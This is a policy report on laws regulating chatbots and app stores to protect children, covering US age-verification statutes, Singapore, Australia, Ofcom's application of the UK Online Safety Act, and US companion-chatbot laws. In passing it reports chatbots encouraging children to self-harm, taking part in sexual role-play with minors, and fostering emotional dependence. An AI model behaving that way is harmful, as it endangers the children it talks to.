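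Apple and Google run the main app stores on nearly all phones sold outside China. If every chatbot relied on these stores to check age, the two companies would choose the methods, error rates and appeals process for almost everyone. Google would also check ages for competitors of its own chatbot, Gemini. A small provider would save the cost of its own checks but could do little if the store's checks were poor. ITIF, a think tank that receives money from technology companies, made the objection on free speech grounds in its *Amicus Brief to the Supreme Court of the United States* (2026), writing that Texas had "deputized private app-store operators" as gatekeepers to protected speech.

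### Who argues for each side

Meta has campaigned for checks at the store, and Snap and X joined it in welcoming Utah's law. With store checks, all three would avoid much of the cost of checking ages, keep their sign-up process short, and share the blame when a child gets through. Apple and Google would take on that cost and some of the blame, so they have generally wanted apps to keep responsibility for their own users. Both have still built the interfaces, and Google supported California's law, which requires much less of stores than the Texas act.

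Chatbot providers' interests differ. OpenAI also supported the Californian law. Its age prediction can take up to two weeks for new accounts, so a free and immediate age signal would help it. A companion app that depends on teenage users would be worse off if it learned their ages.

Companies that sell age checks earn money when each service runs its own, so their criticism of Apple's checks calls for some caution. The campaign group NCOSE, which doesn't sell age checks, joined the Digital Childhood Institute in a brief supporting the Texas act. The brief describes children whom chatbots encouraged to harm themselves, in apps that stores presented as safe for young teenagers. This complaint is at least as much about ratings as about age checks.

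### The US laws

Utah passed the first app store law in March 2025, and Texas and Louisiana followed with similar ones. California chose a lighter system. The table gives the dates in the laws as originally passed and any known later changes.

| Law | How the user's age is established | Parent's permission | Date and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, SB 2420 | The store verifies it | For every download or purchase by a minor | Due 1 January 2026; blocked in December 2025; enforceable since late May 2026 during the appeal |
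| Utah, SB 142 | The store verifies it | For every download or purchase by a minor | Main duties due 6 May 2026; reportedly not in effect in July |
| Louisiana, HB 570 | The store verifies it | For every download or purchase by a minor | Due 1 July 2026; reportedly not in effect that month |
| California, AB 1043 | The person setting up the device states it | Not required | Due 1 January 2027 |
| Federal App Store Accountability Act | The store would verify it | For downloads and purchases by minors | Bill introduced in May 2025 |

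The reports about Utah and Louisiana come from *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect* (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026). Cobler and Nguyen first published the article in May and updated it on 6 July, so they could have written the remark about Louisiana before that state's law was due to begin. Utah's original start date had already passed in May.

Under the Texas act, developers must say whether their apps suit each of four groups: children under 13, those aged 13 to 15, those aged 16 and 17, and adults. They must also notify the store before a significant change, including one that "materially changes the functionality or user experience" of the app. This duty could cover a change of a chatbot's model, which the stores' own rules do not always cover. In *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit read a material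 change as one that could influence whether a parent lets a minor keep using the app. A new model that flirts with teenagers would seem to meet that definition. A model that is slightly warmer than the last probably would not, although a series of such changes could turn the chatbot into a companion.

The act is more lenient about wrong ratings. The Fifth Circuit explained that a store may rely in good faith on the developer's information, and that a developer is not liable for an incorrect rating if it applied widely adopted industry standards consistently and in good faith. A chatbot company could therefore fill in the usual questionnaire honestly and still get a rating that is too low, and parents would have nobody to hold responsible under this law.

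California's AB 1043, enacted in October 2025, puts the main duty on the company behind the operating system. That company must ask the account holder for the user's age or birth date during set-up, then offer apps a signal with one of the same four age bands. The app's developer must request the signal when a user downloads and launches the app. From then on, the law treats the developer as knowing the user's age range, both in the app and on its website. If the developer has clear and convincing evidence of a different age, it must go by that evidence. Penalties are up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $7,500 for an intentional one.

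AB 1043 does not require documents or face scans, so it avoids most of the privacy objections to the Texas act. But when a child sets up the device, it accepts whatever age the child declares. The rule on contrary evidence partly makes up for this. If a chatbot provider's own software concluded that a user was 13, and that conclusion counted as clear and convincing evidence, the provider could not justify doing nothing by citing a signal that the user was an adult.

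### The Texas case

CCIA and a student group, Students Engaged in Advancing Texas, sued separately over the Texas act in October 2025. The US District Court for the Western District of Texas heard both cases on 16 December and blocked the act a week later. In *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* and the students' case, Judge Robert Pitman applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that a restriction on speech serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. He compared the act to a law requiring every bookstore to check each customer's age at the door and get a parent's consent before a teenager could enter or buy a book.

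The Fifth Circuit let Texas enforce the act from late May 2026 while the appeal continued, and gave its reasons on 4 June. It treated an app listing as an offer of a commercial transaction, even when the app is free, because users provide their data in exchange. Courts apply a less strict test to commercial speech, so Texas would need to show only a reasonable fit between the act and its aim of helping parents supervise downloads. Judge Haynes agreed to lift the block but did not join this reasoning, so only two of the three judges supported it.

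Goldman (2026), in *Fifth Circuit Keeps Doing Fifth Circuit Things*, criticised the court for lifting the block before explaining why, which left the losing side with almost nothing to appeal against. Goldman, a law professor, opposes all laws that require age checks online. CCIA (2026) then asked the Supreme Court to block the act, arguing that it burdens access to an unprecedented amount of protected speech. The Supreme Court declined without comment on 6 July, which leaves open whether the act is constitutional.

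A Fifth Circuit panel heard the appeal itself in early August. Sellers (2026) writes in *A court is weighing whether Texas can require age checks* that the outcome depends on how the law defines an app store. Chatbots show why this is difficult, because installing one means accepting a contract and usually giving up data, which fits the Fifth Circuit's account, but the user receives text on any subject, which fits Pitman's bookstore comparison.

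If the plaintiffs win, the court might not block the act for everyone. In June the Fifth Circuit suggested that an injunction should protect only the student plaintiffs and identified members of CCIA. But Apple and Google are both members, so even an order that narrow could exempt the app stores on most phones in Texas.

### Singapore, Australia and Apple's download block

Singapore's code of practice, in force since March 2025, applies to five designated app stores, including Apple's and Google's. Since April 2026, these stores have had to check users' ages and keep minors from downloading apps for adults. For its October assessment, the country's media regulator had testers pose as ordinary users and try more than 7,000 apps. It flagged 65 as harmful and 24 as wrongly age-rated, according to AsiaOne's *IMDA audits 7,000 apps, flags 65 harmful and 24 wrongly age-rated ones* (2026). The regulator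 was more satisfied with the age checks, which it found generally effective, according to Telecompaper's *Singapore finds weaknesses in app store safety checks despite age controls*.

This is the most favourable official finding so far about checks at the store, though it calls them "generally effective" without giving an error rate. The 65 harmful apps also show why age checks can't replace app review. A store that correctly identifies a 14-year-old will still offer that child a harmful app if its reviewers have approved the app for teenagers.

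Australia makes both app stores and chatbot providers responsible. Its industry codes on age-restricted material took effect for stores and companion chatbots in March 2026. eSafety registered the codes and can enforce them with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Stores have to keep minors away from apps for adults, and companion chatbots that can produce sexual material or encourage self-harm have to keep that content from children. Providers can no longer rely on store ratings, as the four companion services that eSafety questioned had done. Two checks catch more minors than one if they fail in different ways, but adults also have to be checked twice unless the provider is allowed to use the store's result.

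On 24 February 2026, Apple began blocking downloads of apps rated 18+ in Australia, Brazil and Singapore until it had confirmed that the user was an adult, Help Net Security reported. The app store does this check itself, but Apple warned developers that they might have a separate duty to check age. Brazil's law on protecting children in digital services took effect in March.

Before the block, Apple's 18+ rating on a chatbot was only advice. Now a teenager in Sydney should not be able to install Character.AI or Replika on an iPhone registered to their real age. The block doesn't apply to ChatGPT, Gemini or Meta AI, which Apple rates 13+, although children confide in those too. Some Australian children used Talkie despite its 18+ rating, though they may have installed it before the block began.

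### Ofcom's report on app stores

The UK's Online Safety Act does not regulate app stores, but it required Ofcom to study what part they play in children's exposure to harmful content, how far stores already check ages and whether more checks would protect children better. Ofcom's January contract notice, *App Store Technical Deep Dive and Digital Ecosystem Analysis* (2026), describes the research it bought for this purpose, including a model of how children move from stores to other services.

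Ofcom published its report on children's use of app stores on 29 October 2026. According to Reed Smith's summary, stores could do more to use highly effective age assurance and should offer better parental tools and controls. The government has made no firm decision on whether to regulate app stores.

Ofcom did not include age signals among the four methods it listed the same day for an age limit of 16. Baker (2026), of the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, questioned the omission. Someone whose age Apple, Google or Microsoft has already checked gives up less privacy by sharing the result than by handing their data to another company.

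The two documents are easier to reconcile if a signal is treated as a way to pass on the result of an age check, not as a way to check age. All four of Ofcom's methods establish an age, and a store could use any of them. If Apple matched a passport to a selfie and passed on "16 or over", the signal would carry the result of a listed method, but it would not if Apple passed on a birth date that a child had typed in. A regulator that wanted to allow signals could require each one to include the type of check used and when it took place. Apple's interface can already include the type of check.

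### Pornhub's reliance on Apple

An investigation of Pornhub will test whether a service can leave its age check to Apple and still meet its own duties. There is no comparable case about a chatbot. Aylo, the company behind the site, restricted UK access early in 2026 and partly reversed this in May. Figueiredo (2026), in *Pornhub reopens UK access via Apple age checks*, reported that people without a Pornhub account could use the site again if they had proved their age through Apple's checks on their device. Ofcom replied at once that it would scrutinise the arrangement and that the platform, not the device maker, was responsible.

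With this arrangement, users don't have to send Pornhub a passport or photograph, and they have their age checked once on the phone instead of on each site. It also partly answers the objection about browsers, because the website uses the device's age check.

The Age Verification Providers Association, which represents companies that sell age checks, raised the main objection on the day the site reopened. It argued in *Pornhub's access for Apple users in the UK does not clearly achieve compliance* (2026) that Pornhub does not check the user itself and cannot know whether the adult who verified their age with Apple is the person holding the phone. The objection is sound, but it also applies to one-off checks at sign-up. It applies more strongly to Apple's check because people unlock their phones for many reasons and may lend them to a child without thinking of pornography.

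On 23 September 2026 Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation into Aylo. According to Reed Smith, Ofcom is concerned that Aylo may not have examined Apple's age-check process carefully enough before relying on it, and that the process may therefore not be highly effective. The investigation will also cover Aylo's own assessment of whether children can access the site, but not how Apple operates its checks. Three weeks before opening the investigation, Ofcom had published questions for services to put to companies that check ages for them, covering test results, ways around the check, appeals, challenge ages and liveness detection.

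Whether Aylo's process works depends largely on Apple's error rates, but Apple is not under investigation, and a website has little power to make Apple disclose them. Aylo could gather some evidence without Apple's help, for example by asking a random sample of the users Apple had passed to take a second check and counting how many were minors. The result would be uncertain if some users left instead of taking the second check, since minors have more reason to leave than adults.

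Utah's law would treat the same situation differently, because it protects a developer that relied in good faith on a store's age data. This gives a small provider certainty but less reason to look for the store's mistakes. Ofcom's approach gives the provider a reason to keep looking, at the risk that only large companies can afford to. If Ofcom finds against Aylo merely for failing to ask enough questions, a UK companion chatbot could still use Apple's signal after asking those questions. If Ofcom finds that no signal from a device can show who is using the device, the provider would have to run its own check, and a British adult who had already proved their age to Apple would have to prove it again.

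## Chatbots under the UK Online Safety Act

In many cases, the Online Safety Act doesn't require the provider of a companion chatbot to check users' ages, so it doesn't matter to the provider whether Ofcom accepts Apple's age checks. Parliament passed the Act in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's launch. It covers services on which people share content, search the web or view pornography, and it has no separate category for chatbots.

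### Three routes into the Act

Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains the three ways a chatbot can fall under the Act, and Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) gives examples of each.

- A **user-to-user service** is one on which people may encounter content that other users generate, upload or share. A chatbot qualifies if several people can talk to it in a group chat, or if users can create characters and offer them to others. Ofcom treats everything that such a character writes as user-generated content.
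- A **search service** lets people search more than one website or database. Ofcom's example is a chatbot that answers a health question with live results from medical websites and patient forums.
- A **publisher of pornographic content** displays pornography itself, and this includes pornography that its chatbot generates.

Part 3 of the Act contains the duties for user-to-user and search services, and Part 5 those for publishers of pornography.

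| Route | Main duties | When the Act requires highly effective age assurance |
|---|---|---|
| User-to-user | Assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and, if children are likely to use the service, of content harmful to children | When the service allows pornography or material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders |
| Search | The same, for content in or reached through search results | Never |
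| Pornography | Ensure that children cannot normally encounter the pornography | Always |

A user-to-user provider that bans the material for everyone avoids the compulsory age check, but it must enforce the ban, which for a chatbot mostly means filtering its replies.

The Act does not cover a chatbot at all if people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornographic content. In a statement of 3 February, Ofcom (2026) added that the Act may cover a chatbot without covering everything it writes. A reply falls outside Part 3 if it involves no search and the user doesn't share it with anyone, even if the same product has duties for other reasons.

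### Four products

| Product | Route | Compulsory age check | What the Act leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app with user-made public characters | User-to-user | Only if it allows the most harmful material, such as explicit images | Probably the replies of characters that the company made |
| One-to-one companion without search or explicit images | None | No | Everything |
| Assistant that searches the web | Search | No | Replies written without a search |
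| One-to-one companion that generates explicit images | Pornography | Yes | Everything except the pornography |

Character.AI and Talkie are apps with user-made characters. *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Winston Taylor, explains how a model's words can legally be a user's content. Under the Act, a user's content includes content the user generates using software, even if somebody else controls the software.

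The same reasoning leaves out characters that the company itself runs, because no user generated their replies. If two characters in one app said the same thing to a child, the provider's safety duties might therefore apply to only one of them. Winston Taylor raises the same doubt about the AI accounts that Meta runs on Instagram.

The firm uses Replika as its example of a one-to-one companion and compares such companions to a game in which players never meet. If Replika let users publish their companions for others to talk to, it would become a user-to-user service.

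Assistants are harder to classify. Winston Taylor thinks ChatGPT's search function could well be a search engine under the Act, but finds the Act's definition somewhat circular. It is also unclear whether a company that sends users' questions to another company's search engine controls the search enough to count as the provider. The European Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK online safety update* (2026), but that decision doesn't bind Ofcom.

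Even if ChatGPT is a search service, the Act may protect a teenager for only part of a conversation. When a 14-year-old asks an assistant how to lose weight fast and it searches the web for the answer, its provider has a duty to reduce the risk of harmful results. The Act doesn't apply to the reply if the model answers from its training, and the child may not notice the difference.

The provider of the companion that generates explicit images has the strictest duty, but that duty covers only the pornography. The provider could apparently put the age check in front of the image generator and leave the rest of the app open, so a 13-year-old could still form an attachment to the character through text chat.

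### Sexual content in text

Most sexual role-play with a chatbot is written, and neither of the Act's requirements for age checks on pornography covers text. According to Ofcom's 2024 letter, Part 5 applies to pornography "in image, video or audio form". For user-to-user services, section 61 excludes text-only pornography from its list of the most harmful kinds of content. A companion app can therefore write erotica for a 14-year-old without breaking either rule.

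The exclusion presumably protects written fiction. Without it, a website for amateur novelists might have to check the age of every reader because of a few explicit chapters. The case for the exclusion is weaker for a chatbot, which writes the scene for one reader, responds to what that reader says and may continue for hours.

A provider that adds voice calls to a text-only companion might have to start checking users' ages, even if the character behaves exactly as before. When the companion speaks the same words aloud, the result is audio, which Part 5 does cover if the content is pornographic.

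The Act partly regulates sexual text on user-to-user services through a residual category for other content that presents a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children. A provider must consider whether its characters' replies fall into this category and must assess and manage the risk, but it may decide that filters are enough. Even this duty does not apply to one-to-one companions such as Replika.

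### Grok and the gap in the Act

The gap was clearest in January 2026, when people were using Grok's account on the social network X to make sexual deepfakes of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It could investigate because X is a user-to-user service, where one user's image can reach others.

xAI also offers Grok as a separate product, and there Ofcom found that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images. The same model could produce the same picture in both places, but in the standalone product nobody had shared it. Ofcom could only examine whether xAI had broken the rule on age checks for pornography, and in February it was still deciding whether to open an investigation into that. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, opened its own investigation into both companies,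 because data protection law doesn't depend on whether users share what they create.

In October Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the X investigation, nine months after it began.

The gap in the Act's protection of children is widest for chatbot conversations without images. A one-to-one companion chatbot could encourage a 13-year-old to stop eating without its provider breaching any duty under the Act. Other laws, such as data protection law or the ordinary criminal law, might still apply, but Ofcom could not demand a risk assessment or an age check.

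### The Novi investigation

Ofcom opened its first investigation of an AI companion service on 15 January 2026. The investigation concerns Joi.com, a site run by Novi Ltd where people talk to AI characters. The site had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025, including 100,000 to 300,000 in the UK, according to Ofcom (2026).

Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd’s compliance* (2026) covers two suspected failures. Novi may not have used highly effective age assurance to keep children from pornography, as section 12 of the Act requires, and may not have carried out and recorded an assessment of whether children can access its service, as section 36 requires.

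Both sections belong to Part 3, so Ofcom is treating Joi.com as a service with user-generated content and not as a publisher of its own pornography. A decision against Novi would confirm that an app with shared characters and explicit material needs proper age checks, but it would not settle how Part 5 applies to a companion that generates images for one user in private.

Ofcom has already applied Part 5 to another kind of generative AI. It fined Itai Tech £50,000 for failing to keep children from pornography on its "nudification" site, which alters photographs to make the people in them appear naked (Ofcom, *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply*). The case suggests that pornography counts as the provider's own when the provider's software makes it on request.

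The Novi case was still open in June 2026, and Ofcom does not appear to have announced a decision since. Before deciding, Ofcom must send the company a provisional decision and consider its reply. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of the company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Actual fines have been far smaller. In September Ofcom fined the pornography provider Xgroovy £700,000 for inadequate age checks, Lewis Silkin reports.

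### Why Ofcom did not add chatbot content to the harmful categories

The Act sorts content harmful to children into categories, and Ofcom must report at least every three years on whether those categories should change. In its first such report, in October 2026, Ofcom recommended adding body stigma content and depression content to the "priority" category, as EconoTimes reported. It did not recommend adding chatbot content.

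The report's remit probably explains most of this. In its *Call for evidence* (2026), Ofcom asked how often children encounter harmful content on regulated user-to-user and search services, what harm it does them, and whether the categories should change. A one-to-one companion chatbot is neither kind of service, so a study of regulated services would largely exclude it.

Adding a new category to the list would not have closed the gap either, because the list determines what a regulated service must protect children from, not which services the Act regulates. If Parliament had added "harmful chatbot replies", Character.AI would have had another item to assess, but Replika would still have had nothing to assess because the Act would not have covered it.

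The categories also describe what content is about. On a regulated service, a message that encourages self-harm is in the most serious category whether a person or a model wrote it. A "chatbot content" category would describe only where a message came from, so it would group dangerous diet advice with help with fractions.

Emotional dependence is the best candidate for a new category, because no existing one covers it. But it is hard to define as a kind of content, because each reply may be harmless on its own. A rule about how a product behaves, such as a limit on messages that beg users to stay, would suit it better.

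Evidence-gathering was also at an early stage. Ofcom's call for evidence closed in March, and Ofcom did not announce its own research on chatbot services until June.

### The planned rules

The government is pursuing two changes for chatbots, alongside its ban on social media for under-16s.

On 15 June 2026, Kendall, then technology secretary, told Ofcom in a letter that the government would "ban AI chatbots from offering sexually explicit content to under-18s" (Kendall (2026), in *June progress statement*). Kendall also announced the social media ban in that letter. Andy Burnham's government, which took office over the summer, has kept the timetable for the social media ban, which is due to take effect from spring 2027.

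Ofcom's *Open letter on reminding services of their duties under the OSA* (2026), from August, describes the chatbot pledge more narrowly, as a plan to keep under-18s from chatbot services that "primarily offer sexualised content". The June wording would stop ChatGPT from writing an explicit story for a 16-year-old, while the August wording would cover Joi.com but probably not ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok, because sexual content is a small part of what they offer. Neither version makes clear whether text alone would count.

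The second change concerns illegal content. Section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act to deal with illegal AI-generated material. On 8 December, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) opened a consultation on how to use that power (*Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026). The proposals would require providers of standalone chatbots to assess and reduce the risk that their products generate illegal content, such as child sexual abuse images or encouragement to suicide.

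| Planned rule | Who or what it restricts | Legal basis | Position on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media ban | Under-16s' use of social media | Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 | Government had planned to lay the legislation in December and pass it before Christmas |
| Sexual content from chatbots | Under-18s' access to explicit content, or to services that mainly offer it | Probably the same Act | Apparently nothing laid |
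| Illegal content from chatbots | What chatbots generate for users of any age | Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Consultation open until 26 January 2027; regulations due to follow in 2027 |

Kendall did not say which Act the government would use for the ban on sexual content. The power in the Crime and Policing Act seems unsuitable because it covers illegal material, and most erotica is legal. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act is more likely, since the government is using it for the other age limits announced the same day. Ministers must report to Parliament by 31 December on their progress with the illegal-content rules.

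The social media ban would exclude a 15-year-old from a whole service, while the chatbot rule pledged in June would let the same child use a chatbot as long as it withheld explicit material. A 15-year-old barred from Instagram could therefore still use Replika if Replika's own adult age limit failed to keep them out. Apps with user-made characters are user-to-user services under the Online Safety Act, but whether the ban covers them will depend on how the new rules define social media.

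The chatbot rule would also be somewhat easier to enforce than the ban, because credit card and mobile operator checks work for an age limit of 18 but not for one of 16.

### Objections and replies

Child-safety charities have complained for some time that Ofcom is too cautious. In April 2025 Andy Burrows, who runs the suicide prevention charity Molly Rose Foundation, called Ofcom's response to chatbots "muddled and confused" (The Star, *Regulation of AI chatbots is muddled and confused, UK charity warns*, 2025). He was responding to a report that Meta's chatbots would take part in sexual role-play with children. Meta called the testing behind the report manipulative.

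Ofcom replies that it can act only on harms the Act covers and that any change is up to Parliament. This seems right for one-to-one companions, because Winston Taylor independently reached the same conclusion about Replika. Ofcom has also explained the rules more clearly since Burrows spoke, in its December 2025 explainer and its February statement on Grok.

The reply is less convincing where Ofcom does have powers. Jeremy Wright, a former culture secretary who helped to design the Act, told a House of Lords committee on 3 November that the Act "allows for more action than the regulator is prepared to take" (Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026)). He was speaking about the Act in general, but the Novi case supports his complaint. Ofcom believed it could already regulate Joi.com, but had announced no decision in the case after almost eleven months.

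Technology companies can object that the new power is too broad. The Crime and Policing Act defines an AI service as any internet service that can generate AI content, even if that is only a small part of the service. The definition could include a photo editor, a spreadsheet with a writing assistant or a small shop's help bot. The consultation asks which services the rules should cover, so ministers could still exempt low-risk products. An exemption based on size alone would be a mistake, because small companion apps may carry more risk than large office software.

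Providers also can't rule out every illegal reply, but the proposed duty would only require them to assess and reduce the risk. Damian Collins, briefly the minister for the Online Safety Bill, told the same committee that the Bill's illegal-content duties "did not require perfection".

Many offences depend on what a person intended, and Winston Taylor asks whether intent can be attributed to a chatbot. If it can't, a reply that would be criminal if a person wrote it might not count as illegal content, in which case the provider would have no duty to prevent it. The new regulations could avoid this problem by requiring replies to be judged as if a person had written them.

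The privacy objection is that people tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. This privacy benefits an adult discussing an illness, but DCMS treats it as part of the danger to children, because parents and regulators cannot see what a chatbot writes to a child "in private, often for hours at a time". The new power also lets ministers extend the duty to report child sexual abuse material so that it covers AI-generated images. If they did, some private sessions would lead to reports to the authorities.

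Supporters can answer that a provider's computers already process every message, and that filtering a model's replies doesn't require anyone to read the conversation or know the user's name. This argument holds for the illegal-content rules, which apply to all ages, but not for the ban on sexual content, which depends on knowing users' ages.

The number of adults who would need an age check depends on which wording the government adopts. The August version would confine checks to sexual services, whose users might already expect them. The June version would require the company behind any general-purpose assistant either to check ages or to refuse explicit requests from everyone. OpenAI has postponed its erotic mode indefinitely, so refusing might affect it little, but adults who use an assistant to write or edit sexual fiction could no longer do so unless the company introduced checks.

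Charities could fairly object that both changes together would still leave much of the danger untouched. A companion that tells a lonely 14-year-old that nobody else understands them produces no illegal or sexually explicit content. The government could reply that it has to start with harms that a regulator can define and prove, and that Ofcom needs time to enforce its existing duties. Lorna Woods, a law professor whose work shaped the Act, warned the Lords committee that replacing the present system with an entirely new one would discourage companies from complying with the current one. Her warning is a reason to keep the Act's structure, but Parliament could still add one-to-one companions to the services whose providers must assess risks to children.

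## US companion-chatbot laws

A group of new US state laws mainly targets one-to-one companion chatbots, which mostly fall outside the UK's Online Safety Act. By December 2026, at least twelve states had passed such a law: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. In *Chatbot laws*, Eichen and Leong (2026) counted eleven in June, and Hawaii's governor signed the twelfth soon afterwards.

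Some other states have narrower laws. Maine requires companies to disclose that a chatbot isn't human if a reasonable consumer could be misled. New Hampshire makes a provider liable for endangering a child if its chatbot "knowingly" encourages self-harm, drug use, violence or sexual conduct, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026). It is unclear how a court would decide whether a chatbot had acted "knowingly".

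### The main laws compared

New York's first companion-chatbot law took effect on 5 November 2025, as Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State* reported. California's SB 243 followed on 1 January 2026 and was the first with protections specifically for minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

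California and New York both passed much stricter laws in autumn 2026. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed S 9051-B on 28 October (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

| Law | Chatbots covered | What triggers duties to minors | Age check | What the product must do | Who can sue | Start |
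|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | Companions that simulate a human relationship | No separate duties | No | Refer users in crisis to help; remind everyone every three hours that it isn't human | Attorney general | 5 November 2025 |
| California, SB 243 | Any that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Provider knows the user is a minor | No | For known minors: disclose that it is AI, suggest breaks, limit sexual material | Anyone injured by a violation | 1 January 2026 |
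| Oregon, SB 1546 | Systems designed to simulate a relationship | Provider has reason to believe the user is a minor | No | Refer users in crisis to help; remind minors every three hours | Injured users | 1 January 2027 |
| Washington, HB 2225 | Similar to California's | Provider knows, or the chatbot is directed to minors | No | Remind minors hourly; avoid suggestive dialogue and manipulation | Injured users and the attorney general | 1 January 2027 |
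| New York, S 9051-B | Almost any generative AI that holds a conversation | Applies to every user until the provider has established that they are an adult | Yes, unless the provider removes the unsafe features for everyone | Withhold 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature | Attorney general | 1 January 2027 |
| California, SB 1119 | Same as SB 243 | User's age, or none if everyone gets the protections | Yes, unless everyone gets the protections | Limit time, turn off memory, avoid romance; assess risks before release | Public prosecutors; children who suffer harm | Main duties 1 July 2027 |

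This report takes Oregon's trigger from the Oregon Legislative Assembly's summary of an earlier version of the bill. Oregon's law gives the attorney general no role but lets an injured user claim at least $1,000 per violation, according to Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*. Washington sets no minimum award, but a successful plaintiff can recover actual losses, which a court may triple, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026).

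The other eight states differ mainly in whom they cover and how often the chatbot must remind users that it is AI. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists Colorado, Georgia, Iowa and Rhode Island as requiring a reminder every three hours for all users. Idaho and Nebraska require this only for minors, while Connecticut requires reminders every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists an hourly rule for minors in both Hawaii and Georgia. Connecticut's law took effect on 1 October 2026, according to Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations*. Georgia, Connecticut and Colorado will also require tools for parents, according to Inside Privacy's *State and Federal Developments in Minors' Privacy in 2026* (2026).

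### Whether the laws cover general-purpose assistants

California defines a companion chatbot as one "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and sustaining a relationship over several conversations. ChatGPT probably qualifies, even though OpenAI doesn't sell it as a companion. The law exempts bots "used only" for productivity or customer service, but many people also confide in assistants.

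Oregon's definition is narrower. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes it as based on behaviour, with more exemptions than California's or Washington's. Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have broader definitions, which cover any publicly available service that primarily simulates human conversation, whether or not it can sustain a relationship.

Technology companies are lobbying over these definitions. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that they are trying to shape the rules so that some of their key products are exempt. The Australian survey found that far more children use assistants than companions, so a law that exempted assistants would miss most of the children who use chatbots, including many who use them for personal reasons.

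### What SB 243 requires for known minors

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) gives all users two protections. If a chatbot could mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human, the provider must disclose that it isn't. The provider must also have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

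Section 22602(c) adds three duties towards a user whom the provider "knows is a minor".

1. The provider must tell the minor that they are talking to AI, even if nobody could mistake the chatbot for a person.
2. At least every three hours during a continuing interaction, the chatbot must remind the minor to take a break and that it isn't human.
3. The provider must take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or "directly stating that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct".

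Users of Talkie and its Chinese counterpart reportedly spent an average of just over 70 minutes a day on them, so an average user would never reach the three-hour reminder if the clock restarted each day. The statute doesn't define a continuing interaction, so a provider might restart it with every new chat.

The third duty leaves out much of the sexual material that companion chatbots write. A provider that knew a user was 12 could still let a character write an erotic scene in text, as long as the character didn't tell the child to do anything sexual. The UK's rules on pornography have a similar gap. Washington's law is stricter because it also covers suggestive dialogue, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*.

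Someone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The law doesn't define what counts as one violation, so it is unclear whether three missed reminders would be one violation or three.

### A warning that works like a rating without an age

Section 22604 of SB 243 requires the provider to tell users that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors". The notice has to appear wherever people use the product, whether in an app or a browser.

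Like an age rating, the notice warns about suitability before anyone knows what a particular conversation will contain. It most resembles PEGI's "Parental guidance recommended", which also gives no age. It has an advantage over a store rating because a child who uses the website instead of the app store should still see it.

But the notice doesn't help parents choose between products. Its wording is the same for a companion that engages in sexual role-play and one that only talks about football. It doesn't specify which minors or what the danger is, and parental controls can't act on it. Parents may also never see it, because the law requires the provider to show it to the user, who may be the child.

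The notice doesn't depend on the user's age, so a false birth date can't remove it. It also costs companies very little and requires no change to the product.

### What SB 1119 changes

California's second law replaces SB 243's duties towards known minors with much more demanding ones. As reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), it requires these default settings for a child's account, which only a parent can change:

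- The chatbot can't carry personal memories from one conversation into the next, with some flexibility from the age of 16.
- It can't send push notifications.
- A session can last no more than one hour, and total use no more than two hours a day.

Providers must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, giving excessive praise, or discouraging breaks. Unlike content ratings, these rules directly address dependence.

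Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, the provider must assess its risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. A "substantial modification" includes an update that materially changes how the chatbot performs, so the duty could apply when a company replaces the model on its own servers, even if it doesn't submit a new version to an app store. Independent audits begin by 2029, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Small companion apps could therefore go unaudited for years after audits of ChatGPT and Gemini begin.

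Read literally, SB 243 and SB 1119 would give known minors no special protections in the first half of 2027, unless another statute provides them. SB 1119 deletes section 22602(c) of SB 243 without setting a date for the deletion, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for a Californian statute signed in the previous year. The new protections start on 1 July. The suicide procedure and the suitability notice would still apply in the meantime.

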